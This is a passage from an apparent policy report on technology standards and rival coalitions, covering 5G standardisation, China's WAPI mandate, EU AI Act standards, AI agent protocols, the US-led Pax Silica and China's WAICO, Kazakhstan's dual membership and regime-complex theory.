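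The two main versions of 3G grew out of older networks. In December 1998 the European telecoms standards body and partners from other regions set up 3GPP, whose early work drew heavily on GSM, the system Europe already used. A group in the United States set up 3GPP2 to develop 3G specifications from a different second-generation system. This history comes from Qualcomm (2017), the American chip designer whose technology underlay the 3GPP2 version. China backed a third version, TD-SCDMA, and had its largest carrier, China Mobile, build a network with it.

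Carriers on each side had already paid for their networks and had large home markets, so none switched standards. Switching became easier with the fourth generation because carriers had to buy new equipment whichever standard they chose. In 2007 Verizon, the biggest American carrier in the 3GPP2 camp, chose 3GPP's 4G standard, LTE. Qualcomm stopped developing the competing standard the following year. China Mobile's network also moved to a version of LTE.

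5G did not split into rival standards. The partners in 3GPP, which develops the 5G specifications, include the standards bodies of the United States, China, Europe, India, Japan and South Korea. According to 3GPP, its first 5G release was ready for use in 2019, and it completed its submission to the ITU in 2020.

The camps merged without a treaty, once old investments stopped mattering and the decisions of a few large buyers were enough to settle the matter. That is encouraging for technologies that are replaced every few years, provided that the camps differ over cost rather than security. In 2007 Verizon had no reason to think that a European specification would endanger American security.

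### China's Wi-Fi mandate

In late 2003 China announced that wireless network equipment sold there would have to use WAPI, a security standard developed in China, from 1 June 2004. The United States and technology companies objected. In April 2004, after talks with American trade officials, China suspended the plan without setting a new deadline, as CIO reported. A British supplier told IT World Canada that its sales in China had already slowed to "a trickle" while customers waited to find out which equipment they would be allowed to use.

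China then tried to make WAPI an international standard. At an ISO meeting in 2005, its delegation asked for a joint discussion of WAPI and 802.11i, the rival standard that American companies supported, but the committee went ahead with a vote on 802.11i. Chinese officials blamed "international monopoly forces", according to China Daily (2005). ISO rejected WAPI in March 2006. Vumetric's *ISO rejects China's WAPI wireless security protocol* (2006) reports that opposition had grown partly because of secrecy around the Chinese proposal, and that China said it would keep supporting WAPI at home.

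Both sides had a point. Engineers have good reason to distrust a security standard they cannot fully inspect. But American companies had done much to shape the alternative and stood to lose if China required everyone to license its own standard.

The mandate failed because China relied on foreign chips and its home market was then too small a part of the world market. But China later approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, so manufacturers put both into the same handset. This was a nuisance for them, but Chinese phones could still connect to Wi-Fi networks abroad.

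### How the Huawei rules silenced American engineers

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars companies from supplying American technology to listed foreign organisations without a licence. The listing also affected standards meetings, where engineers explain their technology to everyone present, usually including Huawei's engineers. American companies were unsure whether speaking at these meetings would count as an illegal export, so some held back or stayed away, while Huawei continued to attend.

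Washington took five years to settle how its export controls should apply to standards work. A temporary licence in 2019 covered some work on 5G, according to *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024). A June 2020 rule let companies share less sensitive technology without a licence in standards bodies that included Huawei. CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* explains that this still left American companies with too much legal risk, and that a September 2022 rule added software and some kinds of encryption. In July 2024 the Commerce Department removed certain technology and software from its export regulations when companies release it for standards work. Its stated aim in the Federal Register (2024) was that controls should "not impede the participation and leadership of U.S. companies".

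It is hard to say how much influence American companies lost, but Qualcomm and others remained prominent in 3GPP, so the damage was probably limited. The episode is still a warning for coalitions that deny technology to a rival, because Washington's attempt to weaken one Chinese company temporarily made it harder for American companies to argue with that company about technical standards.

### Trusting the standard but not the supplier

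By 2020 the dispute was about who should build the networks. Through its Clean Network programme, the US State Department asked governments and carriers to keep Chinese suppliers it considered untrustworthy out of 5G networks, app stores, cloud services and undersea cables. The department counted more than fifty countries as members by the end of that year, but a country could join by doing little more than stating its support. After the change of administration in January 2021, the programme's name fell out of use and it lost most of its momentum.

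Britain proposed a similar group of ten democracies, the "D10", to develop alternatives to Huawei. It would have included the G7 states, Australia, India and South Korea, but it never became an organisation. Basu and Sherman (2020) noted in *Two New Democratic Coalitions on 5G and AI Technologies* that the proposed members disagreed about Huawei. Australia had sided with Washington against the company, while South Korea had not adopted the ban that Washington wanted. They thought that bans could help in the short term but that the ten would achieve more by investing in their own industries and working together in standards bodies.

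Individual governments did more than either coalition. Britain reversed its policy within six months, banning Huawei from 5G in July 2020 and giving carriers until 2027 to remove its equipment. Singapore's carriers chose Nokia and Ericsson, although Singapore was not in the D10. India moved against Chinese suppliers after a deadly border clash with China. American pressure was one of several causes of these decisions, so they are weak evidence that a coalition was necessary.

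None of these governments left 3GPP or asked for a separate 5G standard. The standard specifies how a phone and a network exchange signals. A government cannot learn from it whether the company that maintains the network would obey an order from Beijing to spy on it or switch it off. States can therefore adopt the same technical standard in full while refusing to buy each other's equipment.

The shared standard even makes such a refusal cheaper. Britain could replace Huawei because Nokia and Ericsson build to the same specifications, and people could keep their phones. The government still expected the ban to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. If Huawei had used its own standard, replacing its equipment would have cost far more, and Britain might have kept it. So a common standard doesn't prevent a split in supply chains and can make one easier. Of the four signs of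 fragmentation, 5G shows very little incompatibility between rules but a good deal of separation in trade.

### AI standards: the international and European work

AI has no equivalent of 3GPP. ISO and the IEC share a committee on AI, whose best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, covers how an organisation should manage its AI systems. China's market regulator claims to have led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 are general and 49 cover particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing.

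That total needs some discounting because it comes from the regulator itself, whose examples range from published standards to a smart-city project only recently approved to start. Leading a project also does not let China decide the content, since experts from other countries take part and their national bodies vote. But the activity shows that China is investing in a shared system that once rejected WAPI.

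One of the Chinese-led standards, ISO/IEC 5259-4 (2024) on data quality for AI, may have reached Europe. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes an official of China's electronics standards institute as saying that EU bodies have adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. A reference has no legal force, and the official has an interest in making it sound important. If he is right, however, European assessors are using rules whose drafting China led, which is hard to reconcile with a division into two closed camps.

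Europe's own standards are late. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, and companies need standards to know in detail how to meet them. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver these by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. In October 2025 the two bodies agreed to hand six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

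A 2026 EU amendment then postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the standards were missing. The first standard to gain legal effect was EN 18286, on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the announcement to 19 October 2026. The rest were still in development that month. The Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points companies to a code of practice instead, which doesn't give them the same legal presumption.

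Drafting standards quickly also reduces their legitimacy. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are drafted (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A small group of experts can finish a draft faster, but fewer people can see or influence what it decides, even though the standards will help determine who may sell AI systems to 450 million people.

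Europe could have reduced the delay by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. But that standard mainly covers risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A company that sells worldwide may therefore need to satisfy both. This duplication costs money, but the requirements do not conflict, and one set of procedures can probably cover most of them.

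### Protocols for AI agents

The hardest case to predict is AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing software or buying goods with little supervision. They need protocols, or shared message formats, to use other companies' tools and communicate with one another. American companies created two of the leading protocols. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other.

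Both protocols now belong to the same organisation. The Agentic AI Foundation announced its creation in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its top members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Another 97 organisations, including Huawei and Lenovo, joined in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Membership reached 190 by May, and the new members included government agencies and national laboratories (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's members met in Shanghai in September, ahead of a conference in China, according to its website.

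China has meanwhile written its own protocol. On 26 June 2026 its standards administration presented seven documents that introduce the Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP) for connecting agents. Officials said they acted partly because there was no international agreement on how to identify agents, according to *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for Europe. Huawei helped draft these documents too, as one of more than thirty organisations including Tsinghua University, according to 科技日报's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026).

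Huawei is also active in a third venue, the Internet Engineering Task Force, the international group that writes many of the internet's basic rules. With China's three big state-owned carriers, it submitted a proposal called *Framework for AI Agent Networks* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025). Anyone may submit such a draft, so submitting one doesn't mean the group will accept it, but the proposal suggests that Chinese companies want a place in whichever standard wins. They may get another venue if the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted, takes up standards.

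In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an industry-led programme on standards for AI agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns of a "fragmented ecosystem" if agents cannot work together and gives "cementing U.S. dominance" as one purpose of the programme. Both governments would like a single world standard, but each would like the other to make the changes needed to reach it.

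So far this has produced two sets of protocols but not two camps. Adding a second message format to software costs far less than adding a second kind of radio to a phone network, and the same companies are helping to write both sets of protocols. Translating between formats should be enough for most purposes.

Identity is different because an agent must show whom it acts for before it can spend money or open a file, and the other side has to trust whoever issued its credentials. Software can translate a credential into another format, but it cannot make a Chinese bank accept an American issuer, or an American bank accept a Chinese one. Trust was also the problem with 5G, but here it is part of the standard itself. NIST is working on agent identity too, so the American and Chinese governments are writing rules on the most sensitive part at the same time.

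China's seven documents are voluntary guidance for now, but the regulator plans to make the parts on identity codes mandatory national standards when the time is right, according to 付 (2026), in *破解“信息孤岛”难题 智能体互联系列7项国家标准发布*. That would resemble the WAPI mandate. Trade pressure would be much less likely to stop it than in 2004, because China's home market is now one of the two largest for AI and American chip controls have given it more reason to rely on its own suppliers. Foreign companies would probably do what phone makers did and support the Chinese system inside China. Their agents could then work in both systems, but they would need a separate identity for each, and either government could revoke the identity it controls.

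## Two competing AI coalitions

American and Chinese engineers still write standards in the same committees, but their governments have founded separate AI coalitions. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains that AI depends on. China followed in July 2026 with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose stated purpose is to spread the benefits of AI, especially to developing countries. Kazakhstan is the only country reported to have joined both.

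The two coalitions offer little evidence on the stability of rules, because neither has issued a rule that companies must follow. They offer more on the stability of coalitions, because governments have had to decide whether to join one, both or neither, and the US government has considered making them choose between the two.

### The Pax Silica Declaration

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) is about a page long. The signatories encourage partnerships at every level of the supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. They intend to cooperate on investment security and on enforcing their existing controls on sensitive technology.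 They also "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology.

These are soft commitments. The text sets no binding deadlines for governments and creates no secretariat, budget, admission procedure, exclusivity rule or penalty for leaving. It doesn't name China, although its complaints about overcapacity, dumping and "non-market practices" are the ones Western governments usually make about Chinese industry.

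We can learn little from the number of signatures on such a text unless members also get something that outsiders don't. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) found a few benefits of this kind. American officials offer signatories a "concierge" service for buying American AI products, and at least three members have committed money through their sovereign wealth funds. But foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the Commerce Department's programme to export complete packages of American AI, although some companies had asked Washington to let trusted foreign suppliers take part. In February 2026 a White House official announced a plan to bring partners' companies into the American system, but the department's guidance the next month did not mention it.

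Some observers call the group a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, while the Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees it more as the front end of an effort to promote American technology abroad. The difference affects who gets in, because enforcing chokepoints requires a few reliable suppliers, while promoting American technology benefits from every additional customer.

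### From seven signatories to twenty-five

The coalition's growth looks more like the sales campaign. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined in January 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). India signed in February at an AI summit in New Delhi, and Sweden had joined by the spring. The Atlantic Council says the Gulf states brought energy and capital, India brought engineers and Sweden brought its 5G industry.

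At that point, two of the most important suppliers, the Netherlands and Taiwan, were partners in the coalition but had not signed. The Netherlands, home of ASML, had chosen not to sign despite repeated American invitations. It already restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China, while some signatories controlled no chokepoint. Whether a government signed was therefore a poor guide to how much it helped deny China technology.

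*A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) celebrates Israel and Qatar's membership in the same framework. Their shared membership is unusual because they have no diplomatic relations, but it may mostly reflect how little signing commits them to.

Pax Silica held its second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, and ten new countries signed its declaration that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The EU signed too. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) promises better coordination among allies and new opportunities for European business, and presents the signature as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty". The Declaration's call to reduce "excessive dependencies" is broad enough to suit both Washington and Brussels. The US government means dependence on China,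 while Europeans who talk about sovereignty usually also mean dependence on the United States.

Italy then signed separately in July, so the EU's signature evidently does not make each of its members a signatory. By August there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the American technology policy institute ITIF. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the usual criticisms of the group: it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico. But he defends it as the best-placed group of its kind.

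### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, 35 governments also signed a separate and much looser text, often called the AI Opportunity Statement. Some reports confuse it with Pax Silica. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), for example, puts Pax Silica's own membership at 35.

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, begins its list of priorities with "pro-innovation regulation". The signatories plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", meaning everything from hardware to applications. MLex describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Its tone fits that description, but it names no law that a signatory should repeal and sets no limit on what a signatory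 may regulate.

Washington's promise of access looked doubtful during the summit. An October 2026 article in Lawfare reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. When a reporter asked about this, a State Department representative replied that American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, said that Washington was releasing its best models carefully so that "friends and partners" would not be attacked.

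His reason may be good, but the episode showed partners that the United States can withdraw a model as easily as it can refuse a chip licence, and the Declaration gives them no way to object.

### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 a smaller group went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten signatories as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. They agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). One purpose is to keep technology from people who are not authorised to have it.

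Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups to coordinate this protection and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The working groups are modest, but they are the first part of Pax Silica to give officials from several governments ongoing joint work.

The ten are the founders plus the three states that joined in January and February. The governments that joined at the June summit, including Kazakhstan and the EU, did not sign. Washington may have kept the group small, or the others may have preferred to stay out. Pax Silica now has an inner circle of ten, a wider group of 25 and a looser circle of 35 that signed a statement of shared hopes, some of which also signed the Declaration.

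This arrangement resembles Iverson's tiered climate club, but Pax Silica requires almost nothing of its outer members, while Iverson's had to meet a fixed standard or face tariffs. The arrangement could still ease the problem of states with ties to both sides. If the ten share their most sensitive information only with each other, they can let Kazakhstan stay in the wider group without much risk.

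The coalition's funding is less impressive than its membership. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published by Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet, raises the question of how the United States will pay for and oversee a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. Even if the fund is fully financed, it will be a fortieth of the $10 billion investors plan to spend on one group of data centres in Kazakhstan.

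Large projects can also turn the public against the coalition. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that as the ten governments signed in San Francisco, tens of thousands of people in the Philippines were protesting against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. Hosting a hub is a much bigger commitment than signing an agreement, and the economists' models of coalitions leave out this kind of domestic opposition.

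### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI body in July 2025. Almost a year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters, and the UN secretary-general attended, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The founders included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia.

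Eight more states soon followed. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the agreement had 38 signatories. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports, making China the first signatory to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was not yet fully operational, so it had little record of its own.

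WAICO has the formal structure that Pax Silica lacks. In the summary of the agreement in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a Council takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and create working groups. Any state may join. WAICO's work has three priorities:

- training people in AI and conducting joint research, mainly for the benefit of developing countries
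- matching countries that need AI products with suppliers, and building open-source software together
- supporting the UN's own work on AI and development

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a telecommunications body of mostly former Soviet states, lists two further functions that could matter more for rule stability. WAICO is supposed to harmonise technical standards and ensure that different AI systems work together.

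Any state may join WAICO, but in practice it is a coalition, because no G7 government belongs to it. A Chinese research centre quoted by SESEC estimates that the first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's land and population. Their share of world population is about 40% by standard figures, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that.

The organisation appeals to smaller states because it offers the many countries absent from earlier AI initiatives a place from the start. However, SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own, and leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or members adopting standards led by China.

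China also has less to reserve for members than the United States does. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, so a state can use them without joining. Membership can bring training, joint projects and Beijing's goodwill, but these would be easier to replace than a supply of Nvidia chips.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
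|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Non-binding declaration, December 2025 | International agreement, July 2026 |
| Members | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | 29 at first, 38 by November 2026 |
| Who may join | The Declaration has no admission rule | Any state |
| Permanent bodies | None in the Declaration; five working groups among ten members | Council and Secretariat |
| Main attraction | American chips, models and investment | Training, joint research and a place in the organisation |
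| Exclusivity rule | None in the Declaration; one in a leaked draft letter | None reported |

### How the two governments describe their aims

The State Department called Pax Silica "a positive-sum partnership" at its launch and said it was "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. Its stated aims were to reduce dependencies that others could use for coercion, to protect the materials and skills behind AI, and to let "aligned nations" develop the technology at scale. The Atlantic Council took the positive message seriously and thought it was new to try to build an economic order, not just deny things to China. It also warned that the Trump administration was divided over China and might change its emphasis.

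The Chinese government presents WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call to narrow the gap in access to AI. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, calls it a major step to "practice multilateralism". *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, accuses the other coalition's ten signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and of blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security.

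Each account is partly right. Pax Silica offers its members more than a common enemy, and ten governments formed a smaller group in San Francisco. But the declaration they signed imposed no blockade, and most of the controls that restrict China's access to chips are older than Pax Silica.

China's claim to be acting for everyone also needs some qualification, because China proposed WAICO, hosts it and is by far its strongest technological power. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Brookings says China's ambition is to create an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. Open membership is compatible with that ambition, since an alternative works better with more members.

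### The draft letter

According to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026), Reuters reported on 14 August 2026 that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Its message was that they could not be part of both Pax Silica and China's rival organisation, though it did not name China. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the drafters wrote. They described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment".

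It is not clear whether Washington ever sent the letter. The draft had no date, and Reuters could not establish when officials would send it or whether they would change it first. The State Department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". Twelve days later, Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) still treated the draft as a trial balloon. In mid-September, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* said Washington was signalling that a country might not be able to be on both sides.

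If the letter had gone out as drafted, it would have added a condition that the signatories never accepted. The Declaration allows them to join other groups, and the AI Opportunity Statement commits them to even less. Since neither text is binding, the United States could not have accused a state that joined WAICO of breaking an agreement. It would have had to rely on what it can withhold, mainly chips, models and investment.

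The leak may have helped the letter deter states from joining WAICO, because 35 governments could read about its message in the press without Washington having to defend it. WAICO gained eight members shortly after its launch and only one more by November. This slowdown is consistent with the threat having deterred others, but equally consistent with most of the states that wanted to join having signed at the start. No state has publicly given up a plan to join because of the letter.

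An exclusivity rule would do little to weaken WAICO's offer, which depends more on what China provides than on the number of members. The stronger argument for the rule is that a member with close technical ties to China might pass on chips, models or information. But a condition on how a country guards its chips would address that risk more directly than a ban on joining WAICO, and would also cover countries that belong to neither coalition.

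### Kazakhstan's two memberships

Kazakhstan's AI minister signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026, making the country its first signatory from Central Asia, and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. Reuters reported that the two memberships had caused alarm in Washington. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes the prominence China gave President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph and spoke second at the opening of the AI conference the next day. He began in Mandarin and said that no country should remain "only a consumer of artificial intelligence".

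Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government wants AI to improve the wider economy and become an export industry. In little more than a year, it set up a presidential council on AI, an AI ministry and a national strategy running to 2029. Kazakhstan cannot make the core AI technology itself, so it has to buy from the countries that can.

| What Kazakhstan needs | From American companies | From China |
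|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia H200s in both national supercomputers | No AI chip sales identified |
| Data centres | A planned $10 billion project with the developer Firebird | A smaller role, if any |
| Models | Two main Kazakh-language models built on Meta's published weights | Specialised models for managing water, developed jointly |
| Cloud | A Google Cloud node planned in Astana | No equivalent identified |
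| Research and training | Not the main American contribution | A joint AI platform for science and courses for space engineers |

The Firebird project is the most valuable part of this. Kazakhstan's AI minister says the site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city, will run 100,000 processors, including some of Nvidia's newest. Even if each were as slow as the older H100, the site would have more computing power than Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's data centre at Horinger. The minister plans to have 186 megawatts running in 2027. China cannot match this with its own chips while it has a shortage at home.

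The United States can therefore do Kazakhstan a good deal of harm by refusing export licences. The first supercomputer was already late because Kazakhstan had to wait for a licence. But Washington cannot easily recover the H200s that Kazakhstan already has, and the new chips will be just as hard to recover once they arrive. It can therefore put most pressure on Kazakhstan now, while the site at Ekibastuz is still under construction.

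Models give either side much less leverage. Anyone who has downloaded the weights that Meta or Chinese companies publish can go on using them. A supplier can withhold the next version, but Kazakhstan could then build on the other side's models. China could instead end joint research and training, or use its much larger trade with Kazakhstan to apply pressure. There is no sign that it has threatened to do either over Pax Silica, and it has little reason to, since it wants to show that WAICO is open.

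Kazakhstan can also withhold supplies, because it has large reserves of minerals needed for advanced chips. The Atlantic Council found that Australia and India alone could not meet Pax Silica's demand for them. If the coalition expelled Kazakhstan, it would lose some of the supplies it was founded to secure and might leave more of them to China. A threat of expulsion therefore fails Barrett's test for a credible punishment, because the members would soon want to reverse the expulsion. A threat to delay licences is more believable, although Nvidia and Firebird would also lose a large sale if it were carried out.

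After the leak, Kazakh officials said nothing in public about their two memberships and continued to work with both sides. On 18 August, four days after the Reuters report, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to develop the joint science platform. On 2 October, Kazakh companies and Firebird signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. RUSI still counted Kazakhstan as a member of both coalitions on 22 October, so the letter, if Washington did send it, had not made Kazakhstan choose between them by then.

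Uzbekistan, which belongs only to WAICO, was more open about what it wanted. At a technology forum in Tashkent on 24 August, Bobur Khodjaev, a presidential aide, said that American companies had the best chips and models, that Chinese open-source models were much cheaper, and that "we would like to have access to both" (quoted by Eurasianet). An Uzbek application to join Pax Silica would be a good test of whether the exclusivity rule exists in practice. If the United States rejected it while admitting similar countries, WAICO membership would be the likely reason.

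### Whether these are "techno-blocs"

The political economist Stephen Weymouth argued in 2025 that "techno-blocs" are displacing the multilateral order. He also pointed out that the blocs can overlap, which makes his claim milder than the word "bloc" suggests. A state that belongs to two of them can trade with both and may carry ideas or rules from one to the other.

Displacement should also mean that governments take something away from a universal body. Pax Silica hardly does this, because no universal body was managing the supply chains for AI. WAICO comes closer, since it covers subjects the UN also works on, although it promises to support the UN's efforts. The UN's forum on AI is going ahead, with a second session planned for New York in May 2027, according to Brookings. So far, the two coalitions have competed with universal bodies for attention more than they have replaced them.

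The low number of shared members supports Weymouth's broader picture. Pax Silica has 25 signatories and WAICO has 38, but they have only one known member in common, or 1.6% of their 62 combined members. Leaving the EU aside, two groups of 24 and 38 states picked at random from the UN's 193 members would have about five in common. China is the only major chip producer in WAICO, and it is not in Pax Silica. However, many of WAICO's members had also been absent from earlier Western-led initiatives, so the two coalitions may only have made an old division more visible. More than a hundred UN members have joined neither coalition, even if every EU state counts as part of Pax Silica.

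Emerging economies are also divided. Seven BRICS members (Brazil, Russia, China, South Africa, Indonesia, Iran and Ethiopia) signed the WAICO agreement, while India and the UAE joined Pax Silica. These states still meet in BRICS, which makes the division less like the one between the Cold War blocs.

It is too early to measure whether the two coalitions' rules are compatible. The Atlantic Council would like Pax Silica to become "a de facto global AI regulatory zone", and WAICO's functions include harmonising standards. If each coalition developed its own rules separately, a company might have to satisfy two sets of requirements. If WAICO based its work on the international standards that Chinese and Western experts already write together, it could bring more countries into the same system.

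Trade is a clearer example of why membership should not be over-interpreted. When the United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026, the five countries that faced new licensing requirements included three WAICO members (Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia), but also Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica and a signatory in San Francisco that same month. Membership in Pax Silica did not exempt Singapore, so the coalition does not yet offer the members-only benefit that would make it a strong club.

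Most of what the two coalitions have produced has not yet been put into practice. The UAE has proposed a system for checking where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News. If other members adopted it, they would be accepting a new burden, and the United States might have grounds to give them easier access to American chips. The equivalent for WAICO would be a member changing its technical standards or its choice of supplier because of a Council decision. Kazakhstan's behaviour hardly changed. It was using American chips before it joined Pax Silica, and it kept working with Chinese researchers after Washington's message leaked.

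## What happens when memberships and institutions overlap

Kazakhstan is the only state in both of the new AI coalitions, but other governments also belong to groups led by rival powers. Serbia joined two such groups on 16 July 2026. In Shanghai it signed the agreement that founded China's AI organisation, WAICO, and in Washington it signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for activity on the Moon. Members like Serbia may keep rival groups in contact and their rules compatible. They may also take what they like from each group and ignore the rest. Most of the evidence concerns whether rules stay stable, though the lunar agreements also test whether a coalition can tolerate members that also belong to other groups.

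### How a regime complex works

*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) examined the ownership of plant genes and used the term "regime complex" for overlapping institutions with no agreed hierarchy. For most of history, anyone could take a seed or cutting from another country and breed from it. During the twentieth century, seed and drug companies began to demand patents on what they developed from plants, and the countries where the wild plants grew wanted a share of the money.

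At least five sets of international arrangements each covered part of the question of who holds rights over plant genetic resources. They included a 1961 convention on plant breeders' rights, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property and the 1992 UN convention on biodiversity. If a company develops a drug from a rainforest flower, the WTO agreement sets minimum standards for protecting its invention, while the biodiversity convention promotes sharing the profits with the country where the flower grew. A government that has joined both must reconcile them itself, because neither outranks the other.

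Raustiala and Victor expected four things to happen in such a complex. Negotiators start from existing rules, which shape the new ones. Governments take their proposals to whichever forum is most likely to accept them. Rules written in different forums on different timetables then contradict each other. Finally, negotiators cover the contradictions with vague language and leave officials to find solutions in practice. The formal rules later follow whatever worked.

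The rules on plant genes went through all of this. By the late 1990s most governments had accepted some form of property rights in the genes, although a few conflicts remained. So overlapping rules can become more consistent without anyone being in charge, but here it took decades. This is also only one case, and Raustiala and Victor considered it unusually intricate.

Robert Keohane and David Victor were more positive about overlap in a 2011 article on climate change. They argued that a loose set of institutions could adapt to new problems more easily than one comprehensive treaty, and that different groups of states could work on different parts of the problem. They also accepted that such a set could become incoherent.

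### Who gains from a choice of forums

Forum shopping means looking for the most favourable institution. Russia did this when it took cybercrime to the UN General Assembly instead of joining the Budapest Convention. In their 2018 review of the research, Karen Alter and Kal Raustiala treated such manoeuvring as a normal part of politics where institutions overlap.

Daniel Drezner argued in 2009 that overlap mostly helps powerful states, because they have the resources to follow every negotiation and to start a new one if they dislike the results. If a small country has two officials working on AI, and twelve forums each hold four meetings a year, each taking five days with travel, attending them all would take 240 working days, more than one official works in a year. A large ministry can send a different specialist to each forum. The African Union, which has 55 member states, complained in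 2024 that most meetings on AI governance take place in rich countries' cities, which are expensive to reach.

Small states have one forum that suits them, the UN General Assembly, where each has the same vote as the United States. But the assembly cannot make a powerful state follow a treaty that state has not joined.

### Spare institutions

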